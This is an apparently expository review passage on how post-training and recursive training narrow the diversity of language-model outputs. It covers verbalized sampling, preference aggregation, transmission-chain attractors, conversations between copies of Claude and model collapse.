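Zhang and colleagues also propose a remedy called verbalized sampling, which needs no retraining. For example, the user asks for five jokes about coffee, with the probability of each, instead of one joke. The researchers reason that a collapsed model still gives the most likely response to any prompt, and that the most likely response to a request for a distribution is a varied set of answers.

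In creative writing, the method made answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as direct requests did. It also worked on factual questions with many right answers. When asked directly to name a US state, models kept naming the same few, such as California and Texas. When Claude 4 Sonnet instead stated probabilities for the states, they came close to how often each state appears in RedPajama, a public training corpus.

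Much of the gain comes from asking for several answers together. Human judges scored the variety of jokes from 1 to 4. Direct requests averaged 1.83, requests for a list of jokes averaged 2.93, and requests for jokes with probabilities averaged 3.01. Adding the probabilities made more difference for poems, where the three scores were 1.90, 2.07 and 2.39.

Zhang and colleagues also measured the diversity of poems from successive versions of one open model, Tülu 3 70B. The base model scored 45.4%. With direct requests, the score fell to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after DPO, which is 23.8% of the base model's score. With verbalized sampling, the score stayed near 30% throughout, and after DPO it was 66.8% of the base model's score.

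These figures only partly support the theory. Typicality bias among raters could explain the fall during DPO, but more than half of the diversity was lost before training used any comparisons.

Asking a model for several answers increases variety more than telling it to avoid its most common one. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, studied names such as Elara and Elias, which recur across stories by many models. When they banned the overused names, the models converged on new ones. A method that drew names from a verbalized distribution and penalised repeats cut the chance that two characters share a name from 7.3% to 0.4%.

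### Opinions a model describes but does not express

Verbalized sampling can only work if the model still contains the missing answers. For opinions, *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* gives strong evidence that it often does. GPT-4o described Pew's results fairly well, but its answers varied very little when it responded as an invented person. It answered 20 survey questions as each of five such people, 50 times per question. In 57% of the question-person pairs the answer never changed, and in 80% the same answer came back more than 90% of the time.

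Each invented person was defined only by six traits: race, sex, age, education, income and party. Real people who share all six still disagree, but the model nearly always gave the same answer for the same six traits. That consistency would be realistic if each list described a single individual, since a real person asked the same question 50 times would also mostly repeat her answer.

Raising the temperature does not solve this. When told to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, GPT-4o chose A in all 200 attempts. On some tasks of this kind, its preference for one answer was so strong that a 70/30 split would require a temperature of about 17, but OpenAI's interface only goes up to 2. Shuffling the answer options and rewording the question at each attempt helped more, reducing the distance from Pew's results by 21% and bringing the differences between simulated Democrats and Republicans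 closer to the real ones.

The rigidity grew with post-training. When successive versions of OLMo 2 were given five target distributions to sample from, their average distance from the target, where 0 is a perfect match, rose from 0.236 for the base model to 0.321 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after reinforcement learning. Additional ordinary pretraining did not increase the distance for Qwen2.5. A version trained on trillions of extra tokens, mostly for coding, scored 0.168, compared with 0.203 for its base model and 0.540 for the instruction-tuned version.

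More training on one side of an issue can make a model less able to express the other. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 on everyday dilemmas with two reasonable answers, each reflecting one end of a cultural scale such as individualism versus collectivism. Every training example took the same side. The models soon chose that side on nearly all new questions. As training went on, they also stopped choosing the other side when the prompt told them to, and they increasingly failed to identify which answer represented that side.

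Despite this, the training does not seem to have erased the opposing view. When the researchers took Llama models whose scores on both abilities had fallen almost to zero and briefly trained them to match answers to viewpoints, both scores rose above 90% on new questions. Such a quick recovery would be surprising if the models had to relearn the viewpoint from nothing. Some models that no longer picked the opposing answer from a list could also still argue for it in their own words, although this ability declined later. Ordinary post-training is far less one-sided, so these experiments show an extreme that a developer could reach rather than the usual state of an assistant.

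### Where the range narrows

Other stages of post-training can reduce the diversity of a model's output more than preference optimisation does. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared three lines of OLMo 3 models trained from the same base model. The Think models reason in writing before they answer, and learned from the output of two teacher models. The Instruct models answer directly and learned from a broader set of sources. The RL-Zero models skipped both supervised fine-tuning and DPO. The researchers sampled 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning.

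| Change, as % of the base model's diversity | Think | Instruct | RL-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | −62 | −38 | – |
| DPO | −4 | −23 | – |
| Reinforcement learning | +4 | −5 | −7 |
| Diversity left at the end | 38 | 34 | 93 |

The Think and Instruct models were trained with the same methods in the same order, so the difference between them probably comes from the data. The Instruct models started from the fine-tuned Think model, and training on broader data recovered a median of 40% of the diversity that model had lost. Preventing the Think models from reasoning did not make their answers more varied.

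The loss was especially large on PRISM, a set of conversations about contested values, where the Think model's diversity fell by 78%. But similar answers can still disagree. On a separate measure of contradiction, the final Think model's PRISM answers still contradicted each other on balance, while the Instruct model's no longer did. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether the Think model's answers reflected several positions or were merely inconsistent. Similarity in meaning is evidently a rough guide to how much disagreement a model has lost.

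### One answer from many models

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, found that different models may narrow in similar directions, so a person may not recover much of the range by consulting several. They collected 26,070 open-ended requests that people had made to GPT-4, and put 100 of them to more than 70 models, 50 times each. To score how similar two answers were, they converted every answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Identical answers score 1.

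When one model answered the same request several times, the average similarity among its answers exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were almost as similar, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair of models. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used several identical phrases when describing a range of phone cases. Jiang and colleagues suggest shared training data or training on other models' output as explanations for the similarity between models, but they did not test either.

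Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that these scores have no suitable baseline. Answers to unrelated requests score about 0.11, but any two sensible answers to the same request score higher because they share a topic, a length and a tone. When Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, the typical score was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of the pairs exceeded 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains, but much less than the original comparison suggests.

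A human baseline is also missing. When asked for a metaphor about time, 15 newer models compared it to a river in 80.5% of their answers. People have made that comparison since Heraclitus, but nobody has measured how often they would choose it today. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online, but stopped because they suspected that language models had written most of the answers.

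Most of these requests were for creative or practical writing, so neither study measures how far models agree on politics or morals. Jiang and colleagues studied disagreement more directly. They had 25 people rate each of 750 answers and 25 people compare each of 500 pairs, then checked how well reward models predicted the average judgment. The predictions were clearly worse for answers on which people disagreed and for answers of similar quality. Part of that drop is statistical, because average ratings in those groups are closer together and so harder to rank. Even so, a reward model that strongly favors one of two equally liked answers will push the trained model toward that answer for no good reason.

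### What averaging raters leaves out

An ordinary reward model gives each answer a single score, even though its raters may want different things. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows that when the data do not record who made each comparison, the model learns to rank answers by Borda count. Under this voting rule, an option's score depends on how many alternatives it beats, averaged over the voters.

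The Borda count mostly ignores how much people care. In the researchers' example, preference learning gives too little weight to a minority of low-income students who care a great deal about information on Pell Grants, US government grants for students in financial need. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 80% of raters slightly prefer an answer without the information and gain 1 point from it, while the other 20% gain 10 points from an answer that includes it. The answer with the information is worth more on average, 2 points against 0.8. But each comparison records only the winner, so the answer without the information wins 80% of the time. Under the formula for the optimum, with β = 0.1, training would multiply the odds in that answer's favour by 4¹⁰, or about a million.

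Majorities can lose out as well. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that the Borda count can pass over an option that beats every other one head to head. Suppose three raters rank an answer supporting a policy first, a balanced answer second and an opposing answer last. Two others rank the balanced answer first, the opposing one second and the supporting one last. The supporting answer beats each rival by three votes to two. But the Borda count gives an answer one point each time a rater ranks it above a rival, so the balanced answer wins with 7 points, against 6 for the supporting answer and 2 for the opposing one.

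Averaging raters' preferences can favour an answer that few people dislike over one that most people prefer. This might be one reason many assistants sound noncommittal on contested subjects, though developers also deliberately train for neutrality. The effect on opinions also depends on raters comparing opposing answers, and Bhatia and colleagues found that public preference data rarely include such pairs.

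### Fine-tuning on people's own answers

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) shows that language models can give answers as varied as people's if they imitate a large enough sample of human answers. This contradicts some researchers' conclusion that models' answers are inevitably less varied.

Their measure is the collision probability C, the chance that two independent answers to the same question are identical. It equals the sum of the squared shares. For opinions held by 60%, 30% and 10% of people, C is 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46. The collision ratio compares a model with the people it should represent:

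R = C(model) / C(people).

A ratio of 1 means the model's answers vary as much as people's. A higher ratio indicates mode collapse, and a lower one means the model's answers vary too much. Sharpening the 60/30/10 split to 78/20/2 gives a ratio of 1.42. A model that always gave the majority's answer would have a ratio of 2.17, the maximum for that question.

The researchers tested four small instruction-tuned models on three large opinion surveys. They told each model which demographic group to represent, then compared the probabilities it assigned to the listed answers with the answers of real people in that group. The table gives the median ratio before fine-tuning on survey answers.

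| Model | General Social Survey (US) | American National Election Studies | World Values Survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 2.28 | 2.53 | 2.92 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.11 | 2.05 | 2.42 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 1.61 | 1.77 | 2.02 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 0.99 | 1.10 | 1.04 |

Three of the four models had collapsed on every survey before Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned all four on individual people's answers. With more than about 3,000 examples, every median ratio stayed within 10% of 1, and with the most data the median ratios ranged from 0.99 to 1.02.

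A model can have a ratio of 1 and still express the wrong opinions, because swapping the shares of its most common and rarest answers would not change the ratio. Skobelev and colleagues therefore also measured the distance between the model's shares and people's, where 0 is a perfect match. The median distance was between 0.32 and 0.76 before fine-tuning and between 0.06 and 0.11 afterwards, so the models had learned the opinions as well as their spread. The ratios also stayed close to 1 when the researchers compared the models with people whose answers they had kept out of training. These checks did not use new questions, however, and Liu and colleagues' experiments suggest that what a model learns about one set of questions carries over only weakly to others.

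### Why imitation converges

A theorem explains why the ratio approaches 1. Let p be the distribution of people's answers and q the model's. Then

|C(p) − C(q)| ≤ √KL(p‖q),

where KL(p‖q) is the amount by which the model's average training loss exceeds the lowest loss possible. As a model gets closer to that minimum, its collision probability has to approach the human one.

To prove this, we can treat two independent answers as a single draw of a pair. The collision probability is then the chance that the pair matches, and the chance of any event differs between two distributions by at most their total variation distance. Pinsker's inequality limits that distance to the square root of half the KL divergence. The divergence between pairs is twice the divergence between single answers, so the collision probabilities differ by at most the square root of the single-answer divergence.

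A model that exaggerates a 60/40 split to 90/10 has a loss of about 0.98. The minimum is 0.67, so the theorem allows the collision probabilities to differ by up to √0.31, or 0.56. The actual difference is 0.82 − 0.52 = 0.30. The theorem is much less useful for long answers because the excess loss adds up over all the tokens, and once the total exceeds 1, the bound is larger than any possible difference.

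A model trained on little data can express too narrow or too wide a range of opinions. Suppose the true split on a question is 60/40, and half of a developer's training runs end at 70/30 and half at 50/50. The runs are right on average, but their average collision probability is 0.54, while the true one is 0.52. This kind of random error, a form of drift, makes models look slightly collapsed. A systematic error can outweigh it and make them too varied. Small datasets can also make a model worse. Early in fine-tuning on the General Social Survey, Qwen3.5 2B's ratio rose from 0.99 to 2.22 before it recovered.

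### What more data cannot fix

Skobelev and colleagues' theorem shows that supervised fine-tuning has no built-in tendency to narrow the range of opinions a model expresses, but only when the training examples are a fair sample of the people the model should represent. If two teacher models wrote the examples, the theorem implies that a well-trained student will be about as narrow as its teachers. That fits the large loss in OLMo 3's Think models, and the narrowing becomes more serious when developers repeat the process over several generations of models.

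The result also doesn't change how preference optimisation works, as Skobelev and colleagues acknowledge. Its optimum is the reference model reweighted by reward, which generally differs from the distribution of human answers. More comparisons bring a model closer to that optimum, including whatever typicality bias and averaging have contributed to it. Only a different objective, or raters with different habits, would change the optimum.

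Dierking and colleagues propose such an objective. The developer specifies how often each viewpoint should appear, and training adds a penalty for departing from that target. They prove that the best solution leaves the answers within each viewpoint as ordinary preference optimisation would have them, and changes only the viewpoints' shares. Each share becomes proportional to

(share without the penalty)^(1 − w) × (target share)^w,

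where w runs from 0 to 1 and grows with the penalty. If ordinary training would produce 89/11/0.4 and the target is 60/30/10, a w of 0.5 gives 78/20/2. In two early tests with a Llama 3 8B model, the method moved the mix of viewpoints on one cultural scale closer to its target while the model learned to favour one end of another. The developer still has to choose the target, and the shares in the training text, in a national survey and in an even split would all give different ones.

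## Stories retold many times by models

Most of the measurements so far come from a model's first answer. A bias too small to matter in one answer may grow when that answer becomes the next input, such as when one AI system summarises another's summary. Transmission chains can show whether this happens. Psychologists used them to study people for decades before researchers applied them to models.

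### What people keep

The psychologist Frederic Bartlett described the method in his 1932 book *Remembering*. Each participant retells the previous participant's version of a story, and details disappear along the way, so researchers can compare how long different kinds of detail last.

*Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments* (Acerbi and Stubbersfield, 2023) describes several of these human experiments. Bebbington and colleagues used a story about a girl's flight to Australia, which mixes good events, such as a move to business class, with bad ones, such as a seat beside a man with a nasty cold. People kept the bad events better than the good ones when retelling the story. The girl also sees a man take an old woman's bag, which could be help or theft, and people mostly retold such ambiguous details as negative. Mesoudi and colleagues found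 that people kept social information, such as a student's affair with a professor, better than facts about the weather or the student's waking up late.

The usual explanation is that human attention and memory evolved to favour threats, because ignoring a threat does more harm than ignoring good news. A language model has no such history, so if it keeps the same details, it must do so for another reason.

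### The same stories in ChatGPT

Acerbi and Stubbersfield gave material from five human experiments to the version of ChatGPT that was public in January 2023. They asked it to summarise each story and make it shorter, omitting information if necessary, then gave it its own summary with the same request. Each chain of summaries had three steps, and they ran five chains per experiment. They registered their predictions in advance.

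The table shows how much more of the favoured content ChatGPT kept, in percentage points.

| Content that people favour | Compared with | ChatGPT's difference |
|---|---|---|
| Details that fit gender stereotypes | Details that contradict them | 5.8 |
| Negative events | Positive events | 11.7 |
| Social information | Nonsocial information | 32.1 |
| Warnings of danger from a product | Other statements about it | 52.3 |
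| Negative, social or biologically strange details in invented myths | Other details | 7.6 |

A biologically strange detail might be a character whose chin hairs turn into spiders. ChatGPT also mostly turned the ambiguous details of the flight story into negative ones.

ChatGPT therefore leaned the same way as people in all five experiments. The results don't show whether it leaned further, because the original human studies analysed their data differently. Unlike people, who had kept gossip and ordinary social information equally well, ChatGPT favoured gossip. It also favoured stereotyped details from the first summary onward, whereas in the human chains, details that contradicted stereotypes had the advantage in the early steps and stereotyped ones only later.

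Acerbi and Stubbersfield think the biases come from the training text, which is full of threats, scandals and bad news because people have passed these on for centuries. This is plausible, but nobody counted such content in the corpus, and ChatGPT's post-training could also have contributed. The request for a summary may also explain part of the result, since a competent editor would usually cut the weather before an affair with a professor that drives the plot. Acerbi and Stubbersfield doubt that their prompt alone could produce the biases, but they did not test other prompts.

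Five chains from one story are also better evidence about that story than about negative or social content in general. For example, the gossip in the third experiment was mostly negative, so its advantage may come partly from its negativity.

Most of the change happened in the first summary, and the next two steps largely repeated it. A summary mainly deletes details, so this is selection among them, even though the story as a whole changes. Ambiguous details are the exception because the model can rewrite them. When it turns a man who takes a bag into a thief, that is attraction in the narrow sense.

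### Fifty retellings

Perez and colleagues ran much longer chains and did not ask for shorter texts. They used six models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and two sizes of Llama 3, and 20 starting texts: ten news articles, five scientific abstracts and five social media comments. The three tasks were to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, to write something new inspired by it, and to continue it. They ran five chains of 50 steps for each combination of model, text and task, which produced 90,000 texts.

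Software scored every text for toxicity (rude or disrespectful language, from 0 to 1), positivity (from −1 to 1), reading difficulty and length.

One of the starting texts is an angry comment whose writer ends a friendship and calls the other person an "ignorant, arrogant, hypocritical blow-hard". After GPT-3.5 had rephrased it 50 times, the writer still ended the friendship and accused the other person of arrogance, but politely. The comment became an essay on authentic relationships when the instruction was to take inspiration from the text, and a eulogy for a dear friend when the instruction was to continue it. Both contain the phrase "love and gratitude".

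### Measuring an attractor

To measure such changes, Perez and colleagues plotted each chain's final score against its starting score and fitted a straight line:

final value = I + s × initial value.

They then treated the end of one chain as the start of another. If the same line applies again, the score stops changing at the value x\* for which x\* = I + s·x\*, so

x\* = I / (1 − s).

This is the attractor's position. After k rounds, a text that started at x₀ has the score

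x\* + sᵏ(x₀ − x\*),

so each round leaves a fraction s of the original distance. Perez and colleagues call 1 − s the attractor's strength. At a strength of 1, the starting score makes no difference to the final one. At 0, the line predicts no pull at all.

Suppose the line for positivity has intercept I = 0.42 and slope s = 0.3. The position is then 0.42/(1 − 0.3) = 0.6, and the strength is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. A gloomy text that starts at −0.5 moves to 0.27, then 0.50, then 0.57, while a text that starts at 0.6 stays there. Each round of the calculation represents 50 retellings, so 0.50 and 0.57 are predictions for chains of 100 and 150 retellings, which the researchers did not run. As a check, they fitted the line to only the first ten retellings and judged by eye that it predicted the results after 50 reasonably well.

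The fit has two weaknesses. First, strength measures how little a chain's final score depends on its starting score, not how closely the final texts agree. If final scores were scattered at random, the line would be flat and the strength would be 1. Second, a single line can't represent two attractors. If half of all chains ended at −0.9 and half at 0.9, regardless of where they began, the fit would show an attractor of full strength at 0, where no text ended up. This is a concern for the Llama models, whose positivity scores split into two clusters. The fitted position for Llama 3 8B was lower than for four of the other models, perhaps because it averages a cheerful cluster and a gloomy one.

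Neither weakness affects the main result on toxicity. Toxicity scores for all six models quickly converged to a narrow peak near zero, and toxicity had stronger attractors than the other three properties. Its estimated attractor strength exceeded that of positivity by between 0.13 and 0.36.

The pull was stronger in tasks that gave models more freedom. Its strength was 0.22 to 0.42 higher when models continued a text than when they rephrased it, and fell in between when they took inspiration from it. The tasks also differ in other ways. A model that continues a continuation normally never sees the original text, so some forgetting is inevitable. But the pull also grew with freedom, except on length, when Llama 3 8B was asked to write a new text with changes ranging from "very minor" to "radical".

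A model's first answer may not predict where a chain will end. On the inspiration task, Mistral 7B's first texts were less toxic than Llama 3 8B's, but after nine steps Llama's were much less toxic. The behaviour of a mixed group also can't always be predicted from its members. When the two models took turns, the attractor was often, but not always, between their separate positions.

### What fine-tuning added

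Perez and colleagues compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B to see where the attractors come from. Tuning strengthened the toxicity attractor but hardly moved it, because chains of base models were already heading toward low toxicity. The researchers suggest this is because developers had filtered the pretraining text.

Hostility may fade along the chain even without filtering. Most writing contains no insults, so a base model that continues an insulting comment, then continues its own continuation, should drift back toward ordinary text. The later text would then be less hostile than the first text but still match the corpus. Post-training makes this drift faster.

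Tuning had a different effect on reading difficulty, moving the attractor toward harder text but weakening its pull. Perez and colleagues propose that tuning strengthens attraction where people share a strong preference, such as an aversion to abuse, and weakens it where tastes vary. Two models and four properties are too few to establish such a rule.

### Why bad news lasts and insults disappear

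ChatGPT favoured negative events, yet hostile language disappeared from the longer chains. Both results can hold because negative events can be described without hostile language. A summary can report a nasty cold and a stolen bag without a rude word. Similarly, the rephrased comment about the friendship lost its insults but kept its unfavourable attitude.

Positivity is the fairer comparison, and the results for it depended on the task. In the rephrasing chains, which are closest to summarising, the range of positivity scores changed little. Scores rose when the models could invent new material. Compared with rephrasing, taking inspiration from a story raised the attractor's position by 0.11 to 0.47, and continuing the story raised it by 0.09 to 0.45. A model may therefore keep the bad news when it condenses someone else's story and still write cheerful stories of its own.

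Acerbi and Stubbersfield's measure is also relative. Suppose a story has ten negative and ten positive events, and a summary keeps four of the negative and three of the positive. The number of negative events has fallen by more than half, while their share of all events has risen from 50% to 57%.

Differences between the models are a less likely explanation, at least for toxicity, which fell in all six. They could still matter for positivity, where results varied by model. To measure how much each difference contributes, one could run the flight story through all the tasks on one model and score the results both ways.

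### Chains as a way to measure beliefs

A different theory treats each step of a chain as an inference rather than a change in a score. Griffiths and Kalish (2007) developed it in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* to study why human languages have so much in common.

In their model, a learner hears some data d, such as a set of sentences, and infers a hypothesis h about the language that produced them. The learner has a prior, P(h), which gives the probability of each hypothesis before any data. Bayes' rule combines it with the probability that the hypothesis would produce the data:

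P(h | d) = P(d | h) P(h) / P(d).

The learner samples a hypothesis from these updated probabilities and uses it to produce data for the next learner. Griffiths and Kalish proved that, as the chain grows longer, the probability that a learner holds a given hypothesis approaches that hypothesis's prior probability, whatever data the first learner received.

The main step of the proof is short. Suppose the learners at one point in many parallel chains already hold each hypothesis with its prior probability. The data they produce then have overall probability P(d), so the chance that the next learner holds h is

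Σ P(h | d) P(d) = Σ P(d | h) P(h) = P(h),

where the sums run over all possible data. The first equality is Bayes' rule, and the second holds because the probabilities of all the data that h could produce add up to 1. The prior therefore reproduces itself. If every hypothesis can eventually lead to every other, and the chain does not cycle, it has only one such resting point and must approach it. Intuitively, the first story enters the chain once, while the learners' expectations enter at every step.

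In the example of the man with the bag, suppose listeners initially think there is a 70% chance that he is a thief. In 80% of retellings, someone who believes he is a thief mentions that he hurried away, while someone who believes he is helping mentions it in 20%. A listener who hears this detail raises the probability of theft to 90%, and one who doesn't hear it lowers the probability to 37%. If the first teller believes the man is helping, the share of listeners who believe he is a thief is 48% after one retelling, 63% after two and 68% after three, and it approaches 70% with further retellings.

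The result changes if listeners always choose the likelier belief instead of picking one at random. They then believe the man was stealing whenever they hear that he hurried away, and that he was helping whenever they don't hear this.

| Prior probability of theft | Long-run belief in theft, random choice | Long-run belief in theft, likelier belief always |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 50% |
| 70% | 70% | 50% |
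| 90% | 90% | 100% |

With the second rule, a wide range of priors gives the same outcome, and a strong prior completely determines it. Griffiths and Kalish found the same pattern in their example with two languages. Chains of learners who use this rule tend to favour hypotheses with a high prior, but the strength of this tendency depends on how much the languages overlap and how noisy the data are. So a chain reveals the prior exactly only if its learners sample their hypotheses.

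### Eliciting priors from GPT-4

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, applied the theory to GPT-4. In one task, GPT-4 predicted how long a man would live from his current age. A computer then drew a new age at random between 1 and the prediction, and GPT-4 predicted again. They ran 100 chains of 12 rounds for each quantity GPT-4 predicted, at a temperature of 1. The chains for lifespans settled after about two rounds, and those for films' box-office takings after about 11.

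The resulting distributions looked much like those from human chains, though the researchers could compare them only by eye. One exception was the length of pharaohs' reigns. People overestimate it because they apply modern lifespans to ancient Egypt, but GPT-4's answers were more realistic. The model either did not learn this common human error or learned it along with enough history to correct it.

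Zhu and Griffiths also used chains on questions that models tended to avoid. They gave GPT-4 a year for human-level AI, asked for the year of superhuman AI, and drew the next input uniformly at random from the years between 2024 and that answer. The median year for superhuman AI was 2042. The theory requires this sampling rule to match the model's own assumptions about the gap between the two events, and there is little reason to think it does. The same problem would arise with attitudes, because nobody knows the rule by which an opinion produces a story.

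### When the end of a chain is an accident

*Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (Cui and Yu, 2025) showed that a chain can also produce a prior the model doesn't have. Its main example is a task from Zhu and Griffiths in which the model sees how many of ten coin tosses came up heads and predicts the number in the next 100. A computer then uses the prediction to simulate ten more tosses. GPT-4's chains had ended mostly near 0% or 100% heads, as human chains do, which suggested the model expected heavily biased coins.

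A model with no prior expectations predicts exactly the frequency it sees, so after seven heads in ten tosses it predicts 70 in 100. If each new set of ten tosses follows the latest prediction, the next set might give eight heads and the one after that six. The number wanders until it reaches zero or ten, and then it stays there because the model predicts 0 or 100 every time. This is pure drift, which population geneticists describe with the same equation. The starting number influences the final result only through the odds, so a chain that starts with seven heads has a 70% chance of ending at ten.

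Starting chains from different places makes it easy to tell drift from a real prior. If the end points depend on the start, the chain has not found a prior. Cui and Yu tried this on six models. On coin flips, GPT-4o mini behaved almost exactly like a model with no prior. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku ended around 50% heads from any start, which suggests a real expectation of fair coins. GPT-4o always ended at 100% heads, apparently because it avoided predicting zero heads, which left 100% as the only value where the chain could get stuck. On lifespans, all six models gave similar distributions from every start.

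They did not test GPT-4, so its coin results could still reflect a prior. But post-training often leaves assistants repeating one answer even at a temperature of 1, so the assumption that a model samples from its beliefs looks doubtful for many of them.

The same test applies to stories. A strength close to 1 in Perez and colleagues' fit means that the final score hardly depends on the first text, so the fall in toxicity passes. A single chain can't pass, because it has only one first text. *Cultural evolution in populations of Large Language Models* (Perez, Léger and colleagues, 2024) describes one chain of 50 stories that changed in bursts separated by stable periods. The stories stayed similar from the 14th step to the 41st, which the researchers interpret as a possible attractor, and then changed again. The word "magic" persisted through almost the whole chain.

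That preliminary study also connected ten copies of a model in a network, where each wrote a new story from its neighbours' stories. The stories grew more alike over ten rounds, and this happened fastest when every copy read all the others' stories. Only an instruction to be as different as possible prevented this. Evidently, models that read each other's writing can start to write less varied text without retraining.

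### Conversations between copies of Claude

Two copies of a chatbot talking to each other form a looser kind of chain, in which both can see the whole conversation so far. Anthropic tried this with Claude Opus 4 and described the results in the model's 2025 system card, a report on its pre-release tests. The instructions were minimal, such as "You have complete freedom".

In 90% to 100% of conversations between copies of an Anthropic model, the copies quickly turned to consciousness and the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by 30 turns most were discussing cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, emoji or blank messages. Across 200 conversations, "consciousness" appeared an average of 96 times per conversation and "love" 53 times. One conversation contained 2,725 spiral emoji. Anthropic had not trained the model to do this, and named the pattern the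 "spiritual bliss" attractor state.

Some evidence suggests that the conversations reach this state from different starting points. Anthropic also ran automated audits in which the model had a particular task or role, sometimes a harmful one, and about 13% of these reached the same state within 50 turns. Most did not, so the tendency depends heavily on the task, as it did in the story chains. Nobody compared the conversations with the training text, but dialogues that end in wordless unity must be very rare there, so this is almost certainly amplification relative to the corpus.

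In the interview *Claude Finds God*, the Anthropic researchers Bowman and Fish discuss possible causes. The writer Scott Alexander had proposed a feedback loop in which each copy replies a little more warmly than the other, and Bowman thinks this is about right. He thinks fine-tuning teaches models to take conversations in a warm, curious and open-hearted direction, and that 50 rounds of this end in mantras. Even a small tendency would be enough, because if each reply were 10% warmer than the last, the thirtieth would be about 17 times as warm as the opening message.

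In the attractor fit, however, a loop of that kind would have an s of 1.1, and the score would grow without limit. As one of the interviewers pointed out, the real conversations pass from excitement to calm and then to near silence. Fish agreed that simple reinforcement would not predict these shifts. He was also surprised that this one tendency dominated nearly every time, when Claude has many others that could have grown instead.

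The set-up may explain the calm ending, because copies that must keep replying after saying goodbye have little left to write except more thanks, blessings and silence. When the copies could end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns, having discussed consciousness and thanked each other but usually without any spiritual stage. Bowman similarly describes conversations on other subjects reaching a natural stopping point, followed by gratitude and then bliss. The set-up would explain the form of the last stage better than the early interest in consciousness, which appeared even in the short conversations.

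That interest could come from how the training text portrays AI, since stories about two machines talking often turn to whether they are conscious. It could also come from Claude's character training. Other Anthropic models show the behaviour to varying degrees, but Bowman points out that they differ in both pretraining and fine-tuning, so comparing them gives only weak evidence about the cause. GPT-3.5 turned an angry comment into a eulogy, so the gratitude, at least, is not unique to Claude. Repeating the conversations with copies of one model saved after each stage of training would show when each part of the pattern first appears.

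## Minority views when models are trained on model output

A finite sample of text can omit a rare view even if the model that wrote it has no bias against that view. When developers train a new model on this output, the new model learns only from the sample, so it may not learn that view. Researchers use the term model collapse when models degrade and lose rare content over successive rounds of such training. It differs from mode collapse, which occurs within a single model.

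### How sampling loses a rare view

Suppose 0.1% of texts express a view, and a model reproduces that share exactly. If it writes 1,000 texts, one of them should express the view on average, but the chance that none does is

(1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

A second model that copies the proportions in those 1,000 texts will then never express the view, and later models in the line will not either unless someone adds new human text.

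The view may instead appear in two or three of the 1,000 texts, which doubles or triples its share. Its average share over many repetitions therefore stays at 0.1%. These random changes in share are called drift, which affects crank theories and correct minority opinions alike. The table shows the approximate chance that a view has disappeared when each model is trained on 1,000 texts by the model before it.

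| Share of texts at the start | Lost after 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 37% | 73% | 84% |
| 0.5% | 0.7% | 21% | 42% |
| 1% | under 0.01% | 4% | 18% |

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) shows where this process ends. If the sample size stays fixed, all views but one eventually disappear, and each view's chance of remaining equals its starting share. A view that starts at 0.1% therefore has a 99.9% chance of disappearing, and even one that starts at 60% has a 40% chance. The coin-toss chains that got stuck at zero or ten heads followed the same rule.

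The end may be extremely far away, though. What protects a view from drift is the number of texts that express it. In a sample of a million texts, a 0.1% view would appear in about 1,000, and it would have roughly even odds of lasting almost 3,000 rounds. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give a formula for the time until a single view remains. The expected number of rounds is proportional to

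D × H,

where D is the sample size and H is the entropy of the starting distribution, which is higher when there are many views of similar size. Public text amounts to about a quadrillion tokens, so they conclude that developers could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of total collapse. Rare views would go much sooner than that, but drift is still a negligible threat to any view that appears in thousands of pretraining documents. It is a real threat in a fine-tuning set of a few thousand examples.

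These calculations treat a model as a tally of its training texts. A real model generalises, so it may give some probability to a view absent from the latest sample, and a fine-tuned model starts from weights that may still encode the view. The learners in Griffiths and Kalish's Bayesian chains could also recover a lost hypothesis, because each started with the same prior.

Biased generation also removes views, and a larger sample does not prevent this. If each model expresses a view 20% less often than its training text does, the view's share falls to 11% of its original level (0.8¹⁰) after ten rounds. Sampling at a low temperature reduces the share of most rare views in this way.

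### The experiment that made collapse famous

Shumailov and colleagues brought the idea to a wide audience with a study in *Nature*. For their language experiment, they fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on a collection of Wikipedia articles. They then prompted it with each 64-token block of the articles to generate the next 64 tokens. They fine-tuned a new copy of OPT-125m on that output and repeated the process for nine generations. They ran the sequence five times.

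Later models were worse at predicting real Wikipedia text. In one example, the first model continued a passage about medieval church towers with muddled architectural history, while the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original articles in the training data for every round, performance fell only slightly.

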